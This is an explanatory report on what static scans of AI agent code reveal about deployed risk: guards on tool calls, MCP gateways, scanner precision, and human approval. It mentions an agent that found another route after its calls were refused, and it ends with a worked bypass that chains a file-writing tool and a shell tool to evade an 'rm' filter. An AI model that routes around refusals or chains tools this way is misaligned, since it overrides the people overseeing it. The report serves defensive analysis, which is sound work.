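# How much static scans of AI agent code reveal about the risk of deployed agents

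## Agents, tool calls, guards and deployed risk

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is a function that the program offers to the model, such as one that looks up an order or one that refunds it. Models sometimes choose badly or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or a web page. Developers therefore add checks that a tool call must pass before it takes effect. Scanners are programs that read an agent's source code and count the places where they find no such check.

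A tool call is a call to a function that the model can trigger, and a guard is a check that can stop or limit the call before it takes effect. For *What I found scanning 3 AI agent codebases for unguarded tool calls*, Guarnelli (2026) wrote a scanner and ran it on three open-source TypeScript codebases. The scanner listed 669 tool calls and found no guard for 553 of them (83 percent). Counts like this one include only calls with an effect outside the program, such as a payment or a deleted file.

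A company running an agent built on one of these codebases learns less from the 83 percent figure than it might expect. Guarnelli acknowledges that a flagged call can be completely safe, because its guard may sit in a layer that the scanner does not read. The figure also counts each place in the source code equally, whether it runs a thousand times a day or never.

### The path of one refund

A customer tells a shop's support agent that a parcel never came. The agent's program has already given the model a list of tools, each with a description and a schema that specifies the tool's arguments. The model responds with a structured request containing the name of the refund tool, the charge to refund and the amount. This request doesn't move any money by itself, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The program reads the request, carries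 out the operation and returns the result to the model. The model may then request another tool, and the loop repeats until it stops requesting tools.

The harness is the program that runs the loop. It forwards the model's tool calls and applies permission settings, so it can provide the first guard on the refund. It may prompt the user to confirm, or block the call because someone has switched the tool off.

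The tool function, which is ordinary code, then turns the model's arguments into a request to the payment service. In a TypeScript project that uses the payment company Stripe, it may make that request in one line, `stripe.refunds.create(...)`, which is the line a scanner reports. An in-code guard is a guard written in the scanned repository, such as a condition just above that line that rejects any amount over 50 dollars.

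The tool function often belongs to a separate program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents over it. Despite the name, many MCP servers run on the user's own laptop. The MCP *Architecture overview* distinguishes local servers, which typically exchange messages with a single harness on the same machine, from remote servers, which typically serve many users over HTTP.

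*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet, notes that a local server runs with the user's own identity and files, but outsiders on the network cannot reach it. A remote server usually gets a public address from a hosting platform, and the common platforms do not add a login requirement themselves. Unless the developer adds access control, anyone on the internet can call the server's tools. A server that supports both local and remote modes can therefore be closed to outsiders in one installation and open to them in another, with the same source code.

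Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026), servers must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. The client, the part of the harness that connects to a server, should ask the user before sensitive operations. Developers can still leave these protections out.

The transport is the channel that carries requests between the harness and a remote server. A company can route tool traffic through a gateway, a service that can allow, deny or log each request. The July 2026 version of MCP made gateways simpler to build. Each HTTP request now carries the tool's name in a header, a labelled line outside the message, so a gateway can authorize the call without opening the message, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers reject any request whose header and message don't match, according to an earlier post on the release candidate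 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Without that rule, a caller could get a refund request past the gateway by naming a harmless tool in the header.

Tool names are a coarse basis for a rule, though. On Stripe's remote MCP server, refunds go through a general tool called `stripe_api_write`, which also updates coupons and customer records, according to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. A gateway that filters by tool name alone has to allow all of these actions or block them all. The MCP specification also lets a server's developer copy chosen arguments into headers, so with a dedicated refund tool, the gateway could read the amount.

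At the end of the path sits the payment service, with checks of its own. Stripe will refund only up to the part of the charge that remains unrefunded, according to Stripe's *Create a refund*. Administrators can also require a second person's approval. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that depend on the amount, on who is asking, or on how many requests have come in a given time. The administrators set these rules in Stripe's web dashboard. For API keys that carry an "agent" tag, Stripe applies a default rule to refunds: it returns an error, holds the refund and waits for a reviewer, and the request lapses after 14 days without an answer. (An API key is the secret that identifies a program to the service.)

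Two companies that run identical code get the same result from a repository scan, but they may handle a wrong refund differently. The refund line reads its API key from a setting on the machine, outside the repository. Suppose one company supplies an agent-tagged key and leaves the default rule in place, so a wrong refund waits for a person to review it. The other supplies an ordinary key and has no approval rule, so the money goes out without review.

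Stripe's approval rule is an outside guard, meaning one enforced outside the scanned repository. Gateways, database permissions and network rules can also be outside guards.

### Reading code without running it

Static analysis examines a program's source code without running it. The simplest form, syntax matching, breaks the code into a tree of functions, calls and arguments, then searches the tree for calls that fit a list of patterns, such as any call that creates a refund through Stripe's library. Guarnelli's scanner works this way, and for each match it looks for a guard in the same function.

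A more demanding form of static analysis follows data through the program. The analyst names a source, where a value enters, and a sink, where it could do damage, and the analyzer searches for a route from one to the other. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in JavaScript and TypeScript*, part of the manual for the analyzer CodeQL, gives the example of a command-line argument that ends up as the path of a file to read, and notes that this pattern is not a problem in itself. The same is true of an agent whose source is the model's output and whose sink is the refund, because the product needs a route between them to work. The analyst still has to determine whether anything on the route can stop a bad value.

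The answer can depend on how much code the analyzer considers at once. Take this fragment, in which amounts are in cents:

```ts
async function handleRefund(args) {
  if (args.amount > 5000) throw new Error("over limit");
  return issueRefund(args);
}

async function issueRefund(args) {
  return stripe.refunds.create({
    charge: args.charge,
    amount: args.amount,
  });
}
```

An analyzer that handles one function at a time finds a payment in `issueRefund` with no check beside it, so it reports a call with no visible guard. An analyzer that follows values between functions can connect the payment to the 50-dollar limit in another function. It can also detect a third function that calls `issueRefund` directly and skips the limit. GitHub calls these approaches local and global data flow, and warns that global analysis typically takes more time and computation. Even a flawless global analysis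 covers only the repository, so it misses the approval rule in Stripe's dashboard.

### Precision, recall and base rate

A finding is any item that a scanner reports. It becomes a confirmed finding once a person or a test has reproduced the claimed effect. We can judge a scanner by comparing its findings with the truth, as the table below does for 100 tool calls in one installation. The numbers are invented, except for the total of 83 findings, which matches the published percentage.

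| | Unprotected in fact | Protected in fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner reports no visible guard | 19 | 64 | 83 |
| Scanner reports a guard | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of findings that are right, here 19 of 83, or 23 percent. Recall is the share of real cases that the scanner finds, here 19 of 20, or 95 percent. The base rate is how common real cases are overall, here 20 in 100.

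The 64 protected calls among the findings are false negatives if the scanner is judged as a detector of guards, because it failed to find guards that exist, and false positives if it is judged as a detector of danger, because it raised alarms about safe calls. Anyone who compares the error rates of two scanners should first check which task each rate describes. The term "missed guard", meaning a guard that exists but that the scanner does not detect, avoids this confusion. In the table, 83 calls have no visible guard, and 64 of those have a missed guard. In all, 20 calls are unprotected.

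For the single call in the lower left, the scanner made the reverse mistake and accepted a guard that does not protect the call. For example, Guarnelli's list of guards includes a limit on retries, which would not prevent a single refund of the wrong amount.

Suppose next that 60 of the 100 calls are unprotected, and that the scanner behaves as before, flagging 95 percent of unprotected calls and 80 percent of protected ones. It now reports 57 + 32 = 89 calls. The number of unprotected calls has tripled and precision has risen to 64 percent, yet the headline figure has moved only from 83 to 89. If *b* stands for the base rate, the share of calls that this scanner flags is

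0.95*b* + 0.80(1 − *b*) = 0.80 + 0.15*b*

so the headline falls between 80 and 95 percent whether every call is safe or none is. A real scanner may separate the two groups better than this invented one. Finding out takes a check of its findings against the truth, and the headline percentage cannot stand in for that check.

Whether a scanner's finding is correct also depends on the installation. The two companies with the same refund code have different base rates, so the same scanner has a different precision for each.

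### From code to harm

Deployed risk is the expected harm from one running installation of an agent over a stated period, such as the money a shop can expect to lose to wrong refunds in a year. A line of code adds to this risk only if a series of conditions is met.

| Link | In the refund example | Can the repository show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code present | The refund line exists | Yes, for tools written in the repository |
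| Code deployed | The company runs this version of it | No |
| Call reachable | The model can trigger it in this installation | In part |
| Call unprotected | No guard, in the code or outside, covers it | In part: in-code guards only |
| Harmful call made | The model requests a refund that the shop does not owe | No |
| Harm done | The shop loses the money | No, only the kind of harm |

Each link depends on the ones above it. For a single tool call, the risk is the probability that the first four links hold, times the expected number of harmful requests in the period, times the average loss from each. If any of these factors is zero, the risk is zero. The company that began with 83 percent has good evidence on the first link and partial evidence on the third and fourth.

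A scan of an agent's repository can miss actions the agent can take. For example, an agent that uses Stripe's remote MCP server can issue refunds without any refund code of its own. It needs only a web address in a configuration file, and that file may be in the user's home folder, outside the scanned repository.

On the second link, Padilla argues that servers in production may differ substantially from their published form, because operators run different versions, add other software around the program and use their own settings. Deployments also appear and disappear quickly. Of 464 servers Padilla confirmed in one round of measurement in July 2026, 41.6 percent had disappeared three days later.

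The tools an agent can reach can vary between users of the same installation. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so a manager's agent may have a refund tool that a trainee's agent lacks. The code shows whether a developer has registered a function as a tool, but the scan behind the 83 percent figure looked for patterns of side effects. A match does not establish that the model can trigger the function, so the model may be unable to trigger some of the 669 calls.

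The last two links depend mostly on circumstances that are not in the source code. An agent that reads only tickets written by employees will meet fewer planted instructions than one that reads mail from anyone, even if both run the same refund function. The loss from a wrong refund depends on what the shop sells and how soon someone notices. A shop that takes 20-dollar orders and checks its accounts daily has far less to lose than a travel agency that does so monthly.

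## What counts as a guard

Before a scanner can count missing guards, its developer has to decide what counts as a guard. The 83 percent figure comes from a generous rule, under which a call is guarded if it has any one of six kinds of check. Guarnelli's published results allow two stricter counts of the same 669 calls. If only an authorization check (a test of whether the caller has permission) counted as a guard, 576 calls, or 86 percent, would have none. If a call counted as guarded only when it had every control the scanner's rules specify for it, the unguarded share would be 100 percent, because 116 calls had some of those controls and none had all of them.

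### The rules of four scanners

*diplomat-agent*, the Python counterpart of Guarnelli's TypeScript scanner, lists code patterns for each of the six kinds of guard. Input validation can be a limit in a schema, such as `Field(le=10000)`, or a condition that raises an error. For a rate limit, the scanner looks for a decorator (a line above a function that wraps extra behaviour around it) such as `@rate_limit`. The patterns for authorization are `Depends()` and `Security()`, from the web framework FastAPI. The scanner counts the word "confirm", "approve" or "review" in the function's body as a confirmation step. The last two kinds protect against repetition. An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and act on it only once, and a retry bound limits how many times the program repeats a failed call. The scanner labels a function "partial" if it has some of the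 expected checks.

*kiff-scan*, also a Python scanner, defines a guard as something on the path that can refuse the action. It recognises about 30 names of authorization and approval functions, such as `authorize` and `check_permission`, and a team can add its own. It starts from each function registered as a tool, follows up to four calls within one module (a single Python file), and accepts a guard only if it comes before the dangerous call. It also accepts the approval settings of agent frameworks, such as `needs_approval=True` in OpenAI's Agents SDK. Rules like these can change the number of findings considerably. An earlier version reported 24 findings in the agno framework. The current version reports none in agno's product code, because it accepts agno's own confirmation setting and excludes 18 findings in example code from the total.

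The guard that *aigis* requires depends on the type of action. A tool that deletes a file passes if it has a generic decorator such as `@requires_approval`. A tool that runs shell commands, which could do almost anything on the machine, needs a more specific one, such as `@requires_consent` or `@policy_check`. The scanner matches patterns and does not examine what a decorator does, so in practice the stricter rule only requires a different name. Limits on retries and on the number of turns fall under separate rules and never make up for a missing approval. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents that repeat costly actions in endless loops, also treats such limits separately from permissions and data leaks.

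ThreeMoonsLab's *Agents Shipgate* works mainly from a manifest, a file in the repository where developers declare the agent's tools and the policies for them, so a declaration can count as a guard. Its *Glossary* defines an approval policy as a manifest entry stating that a tool requires human approval. Evidence that a retry is safe can be an idempotency key in the tool's schema, a manifest entry, or a documented rule against retrying. A release gets one of four verdicts: passed, blocked, review required or insufficient evidence. "Insufficient evidence" typically means that at least half of the tools have low-confidence findings, or that the scanner produced more than three warnings while loading its sources. ThreeMoonsLab says this verdict does not prove the agent unsafe. The scan does not cover tools that the scanner can find neither in a declaration nor in the code.

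The scanners therefore treat doubtful cases differently. *diplomat-agent* counts a guard as missing if it cannot detect it. Guarnelli explains in *We Scanned 16 AI Agent Repos* that its developers would rather flag a harmless function than overlook a dangerous one. The developers of *aigis* made the opposite choice. Their scanner returns yes, no or unknown, and does not report a finding when the result is unknown.

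### One refund function, four verdicts

Suppose a shop's agent can call `issue_refund`:

```python
@retry(stop=stop_after_attempt(3))
def send_refund(charge, amount):
    authorize("refund", charge)
    return stripe.Refund.create(charge=charge, amount=amount)

@tool
def issue_refund(charge: str, amount: Annotated[int, Field(le=5000)]):
    return send_refund(charge, amount)
```

The schema caps a refund at 5,000 cents. The helper, `send_refund`, calls the shop's own `authorize()`, which raises an error if the customer has no claim to a refund on this charge, and then pays. If an attempt fails, the program tries again, up to three attempts in all. Suppose also that a Shipgate manifest lists the tool but declares no policy for it. Under their documented rules, the scanners would then reach these verdicts:

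| Scanner | Schema limit | Retry bound | `authorize()` in the helper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *diplomat-agent* | Counts | Counts | Not among its listed patterns | Partial |
| *kiff-scan* | No effect | No effect | Counts | Cleared |
| *aigis* | No effect | No effect | No effect | No finding |
| Agents Shipgate | Meets the demand for a maximum amount | Does not make a retry safe | No effect | Blocked |

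*diplomat-agent* would rate the refund "partial" whichever of the two functions it reports, because one has the schema limit, the other has the retry bound, and either is enough for that rating. The authorization check doesn't count, because the listed patterns cover only FastAPI's constructs. Even if it did, the refund would still lack a rate limit and an idempotency key, both of which Guarnelli's sample output lists as missing for a payment.

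*kiff-scan* clears the function because the name `authorize`, which is on its list, appears before the payment. But its own documentation describes a mistake that no authorization check can catch, in which a shop may issue a refund twice because the first one has not settled.

*aigis* reports nothing for a different reason: it finds no dangerous call. It examines only the tool's own body, while the payment is made in the helper, and the calls it lists as dangerous involve files, shell commands and HTTP requests. If the developer had sent the refund with `requests.post` inside `issue_refund`, the scanner would have looked for an approval gate, and neither the limit nor the retry bound would have counted as one.

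Agents Shipgate blocks the release because nobody has declared an approval policy. In ThreeMoonsLab's own demonstration, a Stripe refund tool fails for that reason and because there is no evidence that a retry is safe. Another scanner counts the line that allows three attempts here as protection, but under Agents Shipgate that line is part of the retry problem. If Stripe pays a 30-dollar refund on a 100-dollar charge but the connection drops before the reply arrives, the program sends the request again, and with three attempts the customer could receive 90 dollars.

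A company with a hundred functions like this one could truthfully report that every function has at least one guard, that none has a complete set, or that a scanner blocks them all from release.

### Presence and effect

Each of these verdicts records that a pattern or declaration is present, not that the guard would stop a harmful call. The scanners' documentation describes this limit fairly openly. *kiff-scan* accepts an `authorize()` that always returns `true`, as well as a check that runs only when the caller has not set a `force` option. In *diplomat-agent*, a comment such as `# checked:ok — protected by API gateway` moves a call to the "confirmed" column whether or not the gateway exists. Its rule for confirmation steps, as written, would also count a function that publishes a product review as having one.

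In Agents Shipgate's *What's in a release-readiness report?*, the scanner reported 13 findings on a sample customer service agent with three tools. The one critical finding was that the tool for cancelling orders had no declared approval policy. Adding the tool's name to a list in the manifest resolved it. The other fixes were further declarations, stricter schemas and a sentence in the prompt about asking for confirmation. The agent then passed, although the walkthrough notes that "The model behavior didn't change." Of these edits, only the stricter schemas can make a call fail. The manifest entry is a useful record only if someone has built the approval step; otherwise it is misleading. ThreeMoonsLab partly guards against this by telling coding agents not to declare approvals on their own.

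Executable guards can be defective too. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. A verification step found structural defects in 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline agent (37 percent) and in 7 of 53 for a retail agent (13 percent). Nine of the drafts referred to an argument that the tool does not accept, so they would have permanently blocked the tool. The system repairs or rejects defective drafts before use, but a scan that counted rules would have included them all. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) documents that some guards in published agents also fail when researchers test them.

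### Tests for a guard

Five properties determine whether a guard protects against a given harm. The guard must run on every path to the effect, before the effect occurs. In the shop's code, a second tool that called Stripe directly would bypass `authorize()`. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source code audit of programs that run agents on a user's machine, mentions permission gates that act only after the side effect has occurred.

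A guard must also allow or block a call based on its actual arguments. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes capability gating, which determines the tools an agent has, from per-call authorization, which determines whether a particular call with particular values may go ahead. A schema that rejects malformed account numbers would still accept a well-formed one belonging to someone the shop doesn't owe.

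The decision must not depend on what the model claims. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules for agents, lets the agent propose calls but not change the policy or issue approvals. A server for managing Amazon cloud accounts may break this rule. *kiff-scan* lists an argument called `confirmed` among the inputs that the model controls when it deletes a user. If the function took that value as proof of consent, the model would be confirming its own request. A scanner that searches for the word "confirm" could still count the argument as a guard.

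A guard should fail closed, meaning it refuses the call when the check crashes, times out or returns an unreadable answer. Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, treats every error as a denial and denies any tool its policy does not list.

Finally, the guard has to address the harm in question. *kiff-scan*'s documentation gives the example of an order to delete a database, which is harmless for a retired copy and disastrous for the live one. Because the same person with the same rights may issue either order, the guard has to check the current state of the system. *Agenra* also points out that the component that enforces a policy cannot supply a rule that was left out of it.

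Here is how six common protections measure up in the refund example:

| Protection | On every path | Decides on the arguments | Independent of the model's word | Fails closed | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input schema | If the program enforces it on every route | Yes | Yes | Usually | A refund above the limit |
| Rate limit | If all routes share one counter | No | Yes | Depends on the code | Many refunds in a short time |
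| Prompt instruction | No | No | No | No | None reliably |
| Model-based classifier | Only for calls sent to it | Yes | Depends on what it reads | Depends on the code | A refund nobody asked for |
| Human approval | Unless someone switches it off | If the prompt shows them | If the prompt shows the real call | Usually | Whatever the reviewer notices |
| Sandbox | For code that runs inside it | No | Yes | Usually | Damage to files, but no wrong refund |

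If an input schema caps each refund at 50 dollars and a rate limit allows 20 refunds an hour, a wrong refund of 40 dollars will still go through, but the agent can cost the shop at most 1,000 dollars an hour.

A prompt instruction is not a guard as defined here, because it cannot stop a call. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, gives this as a reason for running its checks as code. The model has to keep following a written rule through dozens of tool calls, while reading other text that may persuade it not to. Instructions may well make the model request harmful calls less often, but they do not block the ones it still requests.

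A model-based classifier is a second model that judges tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. Some calls, including file edits inside the project, skip the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It let through 17 percent (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

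A sandbox restricts the files and network addresses that a program can reach. It can protect a laptop's files from deletion better than anything else in the table. But a refund agent's sandbox has to allow access to Stripe, so it lets through incorrect refunds as well as correct ones.

### Human approval in practice

OpenAI's developer guide recommends human approval before side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands, and all four scanners accept some sign of it as a guard. How much it protects depends on how people answer the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of them, while an earlier post from the company gave the figure as 93 percent. Neither figure alone shows that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

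For an experiment in the same post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

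Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier by default, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. An employee who approves payments from a company's account might be far more careful. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the test setting, and it suggests that approval protects better where requests are rare. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

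The content of an approval request also matters. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval and 3 percent of individual permission requests, though many of the plans may be rejected for their quality and not their danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) treats what users approve, at what granularity, and how much information they see as separate design choices, so two products with "human approval" may have little in common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of file damage by agents. Weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them, including 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine and does not show what the script will do.

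More often there was no review, since automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 105. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. An interruption can limit damage, but it does not replace a guard because it may come after the effect.

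Even a firm refusal blocks only the call that was refused. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that found another route after several refusals, so requiring approval for one tool gives little protection if a second tool can produce the same effect. A scan of the repository can find the setting `needs_approval=True`, but it can't show whether the reviewer gets a few requests a day or hundreds.

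### What frameworks leave to the integrator

A missing guard in an application would matter less if its framework supplied one. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit to see what stands by default between the model's request and the side effect. In particular, the audit looked for a fixed rule that checks the concrete argument values and fails closed.

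None of these frameworks has such a check by default. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the shape of its input, and run the tool. A developer can add a step for human approval. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists, then passes on the model's arguments. The Stripe toolkit offers only the actions the developer has allowed, and the API key sets further limits. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer and payment the model chose. The frameworks leave authorization to the integrator, the developer who builds a product on them.

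The audit covers only the public code of particular versions. Stripe's servers may add checks that the audit did not examine, such as the approval rule for agent-tagged keys. Mellafe Zuvic also has an interest in reporting a gap, since the same paper presents ScopeGate as the remedy. Anyone can still verify the narrow claim about defaults, because the paper identifies the exact versions of the code.

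Framework code has high counts of calls without a visible guard partly because its developers leave some checks to the application. They cannot know, for example, which refunds a particular shop owes. In Guarnelli's TypeScript scan, 94 percent of the calls in OpenAI's agent framework had no visible guard, compared with 79 percent in an application, OpenClaw. A company whose product relies on the default path of one of the audited frameworks also cannot explain a high count by hidden authorization in the framework. Any guard on those calls must be in code that someone added or outside the repository.

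### A broad or a narrow definition

The argument for a broad definition is that even weak guards reduce losses. A cap and a rate limit cannot detect a wrong refund, but together they can limit an otherwise unlimited loss to 1,000 dollars an hour. A count that excludes them would not distinguish these two cases. A broad definition also makes "no guard" a stronger finding, because it means the call has none of six kinds of check. A reviewer with little time could sensibly start with such calls.

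But a scanner that accepts any check as a guard, even a retry bound, can give false reassurance, because it will pass some calls that are open to the harm that matters most. According to *kiff-scan*'s documentation, even adding an authorization check "produces false confidence" where the right decision depends on the state of the system.

Much of this disagreement arises because readers intend to rely on different lists. A broad definition of a guard makes the list of unguarded calls more informative and the list of guarded calls less so, while a narrow definition does the reverse. A company can accept a broad definition if it uses a scan to find work for its reviewers, but to approve a release it needs a narrow one and evidence that the guards work.

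A team can also record guards by the harm they address. In the refund function, the schema limit guards against an oversized refund, and `authorize()` guards against a refund to a customer who has no claim. Nothing in the code prevents duplicate refunds or a long series of small ones, and the verdict "partial" alone would not show those gaps. Guarnelli's scanner can list the missing controls for each call, which is a good starting point for this record.

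## How scanners count calls without guards, and how often they are right

Before a scanner searches for guards, which is one of its last steps, it has to find the calls that might need them. Mistakes in either step change the percentage of calls counted as unguarded.

### From source code to a percentage

Khoj, an open-source AI assistant, has a function, `ai_update_memories`, that lets the model delete and replace what the assistant remembers about a user. Guarnelli highlights it among the findings from a scan of 16 Python repositories with *diplomat-agent*.

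The scanner skips tests, examples and database migrations, parses every other Python file into a syntax tree, and visits each function. It compares the function's calls with a catalogue of effects, which includes database writes, deletions, payments, emails, HTTP requests that send data, and calls to other agents. In Khoj's function, `session.delete()` matches the entry for deleting data. The scanner finds no guards, so it labels the function "unguarded". Each function gets one label, however many dangerous calls it contains.

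Unlike *kiff-scan*, which starts from registered tools, *diplomat-agent* does not check whether the model can trigger a function, so its count can include code that runs only when an administrator presses a button.

The headline percentage is the number of functions with an effect but no guard, divided by the number of functions with an effect, and the catalogue determines both numbers. Suppose 100 functions in a codebase match the catalogue, and 60 of them lack a guard. The scanner's developer then adds an entry for writing to a log file, which matches another 100 functions, all without guards. The result rises from 60 to 80 percent, although the agent is as dangerous as before.

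Guarnelli's two articles give these results for individual projects:

| Project | Language | Calls counted | No visible guard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern (browser automation) | Python | 452 | 345 | 76% |
| Dify (platform for language model applications) | Python | 1,009 | 759 | 75% |
| PraisonAI (framework) | Python | 1,028 | 911 | 89% |
| CrewAI (framework) | Python | 348 | 273 | 78% |
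| OpenClaw (application) | TypeScript | 419 | 332 | 79% |
| Mastra (framework) | TypeScript | 185 | 162 | 88% |
| OpenAI's agent framework | TypeScript | 33 | 31 | 94% |
| Examples for OpenAI's framework | TypeScript | 32 | 28 | 88% |

The overall share is 76 percent for the 16 Python repositories and 83 percent for the three TypeScript codebases. That gap is weak evidence of a difference in safety because the two scanners use different catalogues, and the TypeScript scan includes a folder of example code that the Python scan would have skipped.

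Some of the shares also rest on few calls. The highest, 94 percent, comes from 33 calls, and it would fall to 85 percent if three more of them had guards. OpenClaw supplies 419 of the 669 TypeScript calls, so this one program largely determines the 83 percent share for TypeScript.

In Guarnelli's breakdown of the TypeScript scan, the most common effect is running shell commands and other programs, with 486 occurrences, followed by file deletion, with 214. The breakdown includes no payments, emails or chat messages. OpenClaw is designed to run commands and manage files, and Guarnelli concedes that many of its flagged calls are intended behavior.

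### Errors in the catalogue

Many of the scanner's early mistakes came from names. In JavaScript, `exec` can run a shell command or search text for a pattern, depending on the object it belongs to. The TypeScript scanner confused the two in some files, and correcting this removed 17 findings from the OpenClaw results. The scanner also reported the removal of an entry from a list of sandbox types as a database deletion, because "sandbox" contains the letters "db".

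The scanner also matched any function with "deploy" in its name, including `getDeployStatus`, which only looks something up. Requiring an exact match removed 39 findings from Mastra, which has 185 left. Guarnelli checked ten of the 39 by hand, and all ten were wrong. Exact matches can still be wrong because `client.messages.create()` sends a text message in Twilio's library but requests a model's reply in Anthropic's, so the scanner now checks which library the file imports.

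In an early sample from OpenClaw, 30 percent of the findings were wrong, and the corrections reduced the project's total from 471 to 419. For the Python scanner, Guarnelli estimates from a manual review that 15 to 20 percent of findings are wrong, mostly because they flag generic `.save()` calls that write a settings file rather than a database record.

Fixing such errors barely changes the reported share of calls without guards. Even if all 52 findings removed from OpenClaw had been counted as unguarded, its share would have fallen only from 82 to 79 percent, because each correction removes a call from both the numerator and the denominator.

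The estimated error rate may also leave out cases where the scanner missed a guard, since a reviewer who reads only the code can mark a finding as correct even if a gateway blocks every bad call. Neither article estimates how many dangerous calls the catalogue misses, though it does miss some. For example, the TypeScript scanner can miss calls that use a project's database models if the project passes those models through a file of its own.

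### Following values, agents and chains of tools

A match in the catalogue shows that a dangerous operation is in the code. Several newer tools also examine what can reach that operation.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that follows values from a function's arguments to operations such as shell commands and database queries. Each finding has a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 in a function registered as a tool and at 0.55 elsewhere. If the code cleans or checks the value before it reaches the operation, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20, and it hides findings that score below 0.30. Unless another rule raises the score, one check is therefore enough to hide even a finding that starts at 0.90, since its score falls to 0.18. The accepted checks include `isinstance()`, which tests only a value's type. Malicious and harmless shell commands are both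 text, so a malicious one would pass this check and the scanner would hide the finding.

Agent Audit also reads the configuration files that connect an agent to MCP servers, and reports overly broad file access or a missing login. These files describe part of an installation, so the tool can detect some problems that cannot be found in the code alone. But it follows values only within a single function, so it would miss a check or a danger in a helper function.

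On a benchmark of 22 code samples with 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, for a recall of 95 percent and a precision of 87 percent. Semgrep, a general-purpose analyzer, found 10 flaws and raised no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and almost a quarter of its flaws are in MCP configurations, which Semgrep's rules did not cover. But *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing tool, reports that Agent Audit identified no validated vulnerabilities in a real product, the agent-building platform Langflow.

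In agent programs, important connections often don't appear as function calls. A developer may give a research agent a web search tool and let it hand work to a second agent, which can send email. The code only lists these tools and handoffs when it creates the agents, and the framework makes the connections. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) recovers such connections for five frameworks by building a dependency graph. Its nodes are agents, prompts, tools, memory and approval policies, and its edges show how control and data can pass between them.

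The graph can record that the email tool requires approval every time, which a scanner limited to the tool's own function would miss. But AgentFlow's risk query checks only whether text from a prompt can reach the arguments of a sensitive tool. It still flags a path that runs through an approval policy, so the risk count does not use the graph's information about guards. The query flagged 238 of 5,399 projects, or 4.4 percent. This figure can't be compared directly with Guarnelli's 76 percent, because AgentFlow counts projects that contain a path from a prompt to a sensitive tool, while Guarnelli counts functions without a check.

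*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) starts with three functions that contain the same shell command. One passes text supplied by the model to the command, another first replaces that text with a constant, and the third compares it with a list of permitted commands. A catalogue would treat all three alike. Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, draws a small graph for each sensitive operation, showing where its inputs come from and which checks lie between them and the operation.

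AgentSecGraph found 23,866 candidate operations in 65 of 67 agent repositories. It found no visible guard for 87 percent of them, which fits the range of Guarnelli's results, and only a possible guard for the rest. But it could trace an input to the operation in only 41 percent of cases, and it found explicit signs of an agent framework, such as a tool declaration, in only 3 percent. Many candidates may be ordinary code that no model controls. Others may be tools that the analysis failed to connect, since it follows values only locally and is weaker on TypeScript than on Python.

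Cui's results also cast doubt on the claim in Guarnelli's Python article that more dangerous actions are less likely to have guards. AgentSecGraph found possible guards for 51 percent of file deletions and 42 percent of operations that execute generated code, but for only 1 percent of calls to external tools. Cui warns that such differences depend on the analyzer as well as the code, so neither Guarnelli's pattern nor Cui's is well established.

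Even a perfect analysis of each function would miss dangers that arise when a model combines tools. Suppose an MCP server has one tool that writes files and another that runs shell commands but rejects any command containing `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker can get the model to write a script containing `rm` with the first tool and run it with the second. A scanner that counts any check that can reject a command as a guard would mark the second tool as guarded. A call graph, which maps the calls between functions, would not show the connection either, because the two functions never call each other and are linked only when the model uses the tools in that order.

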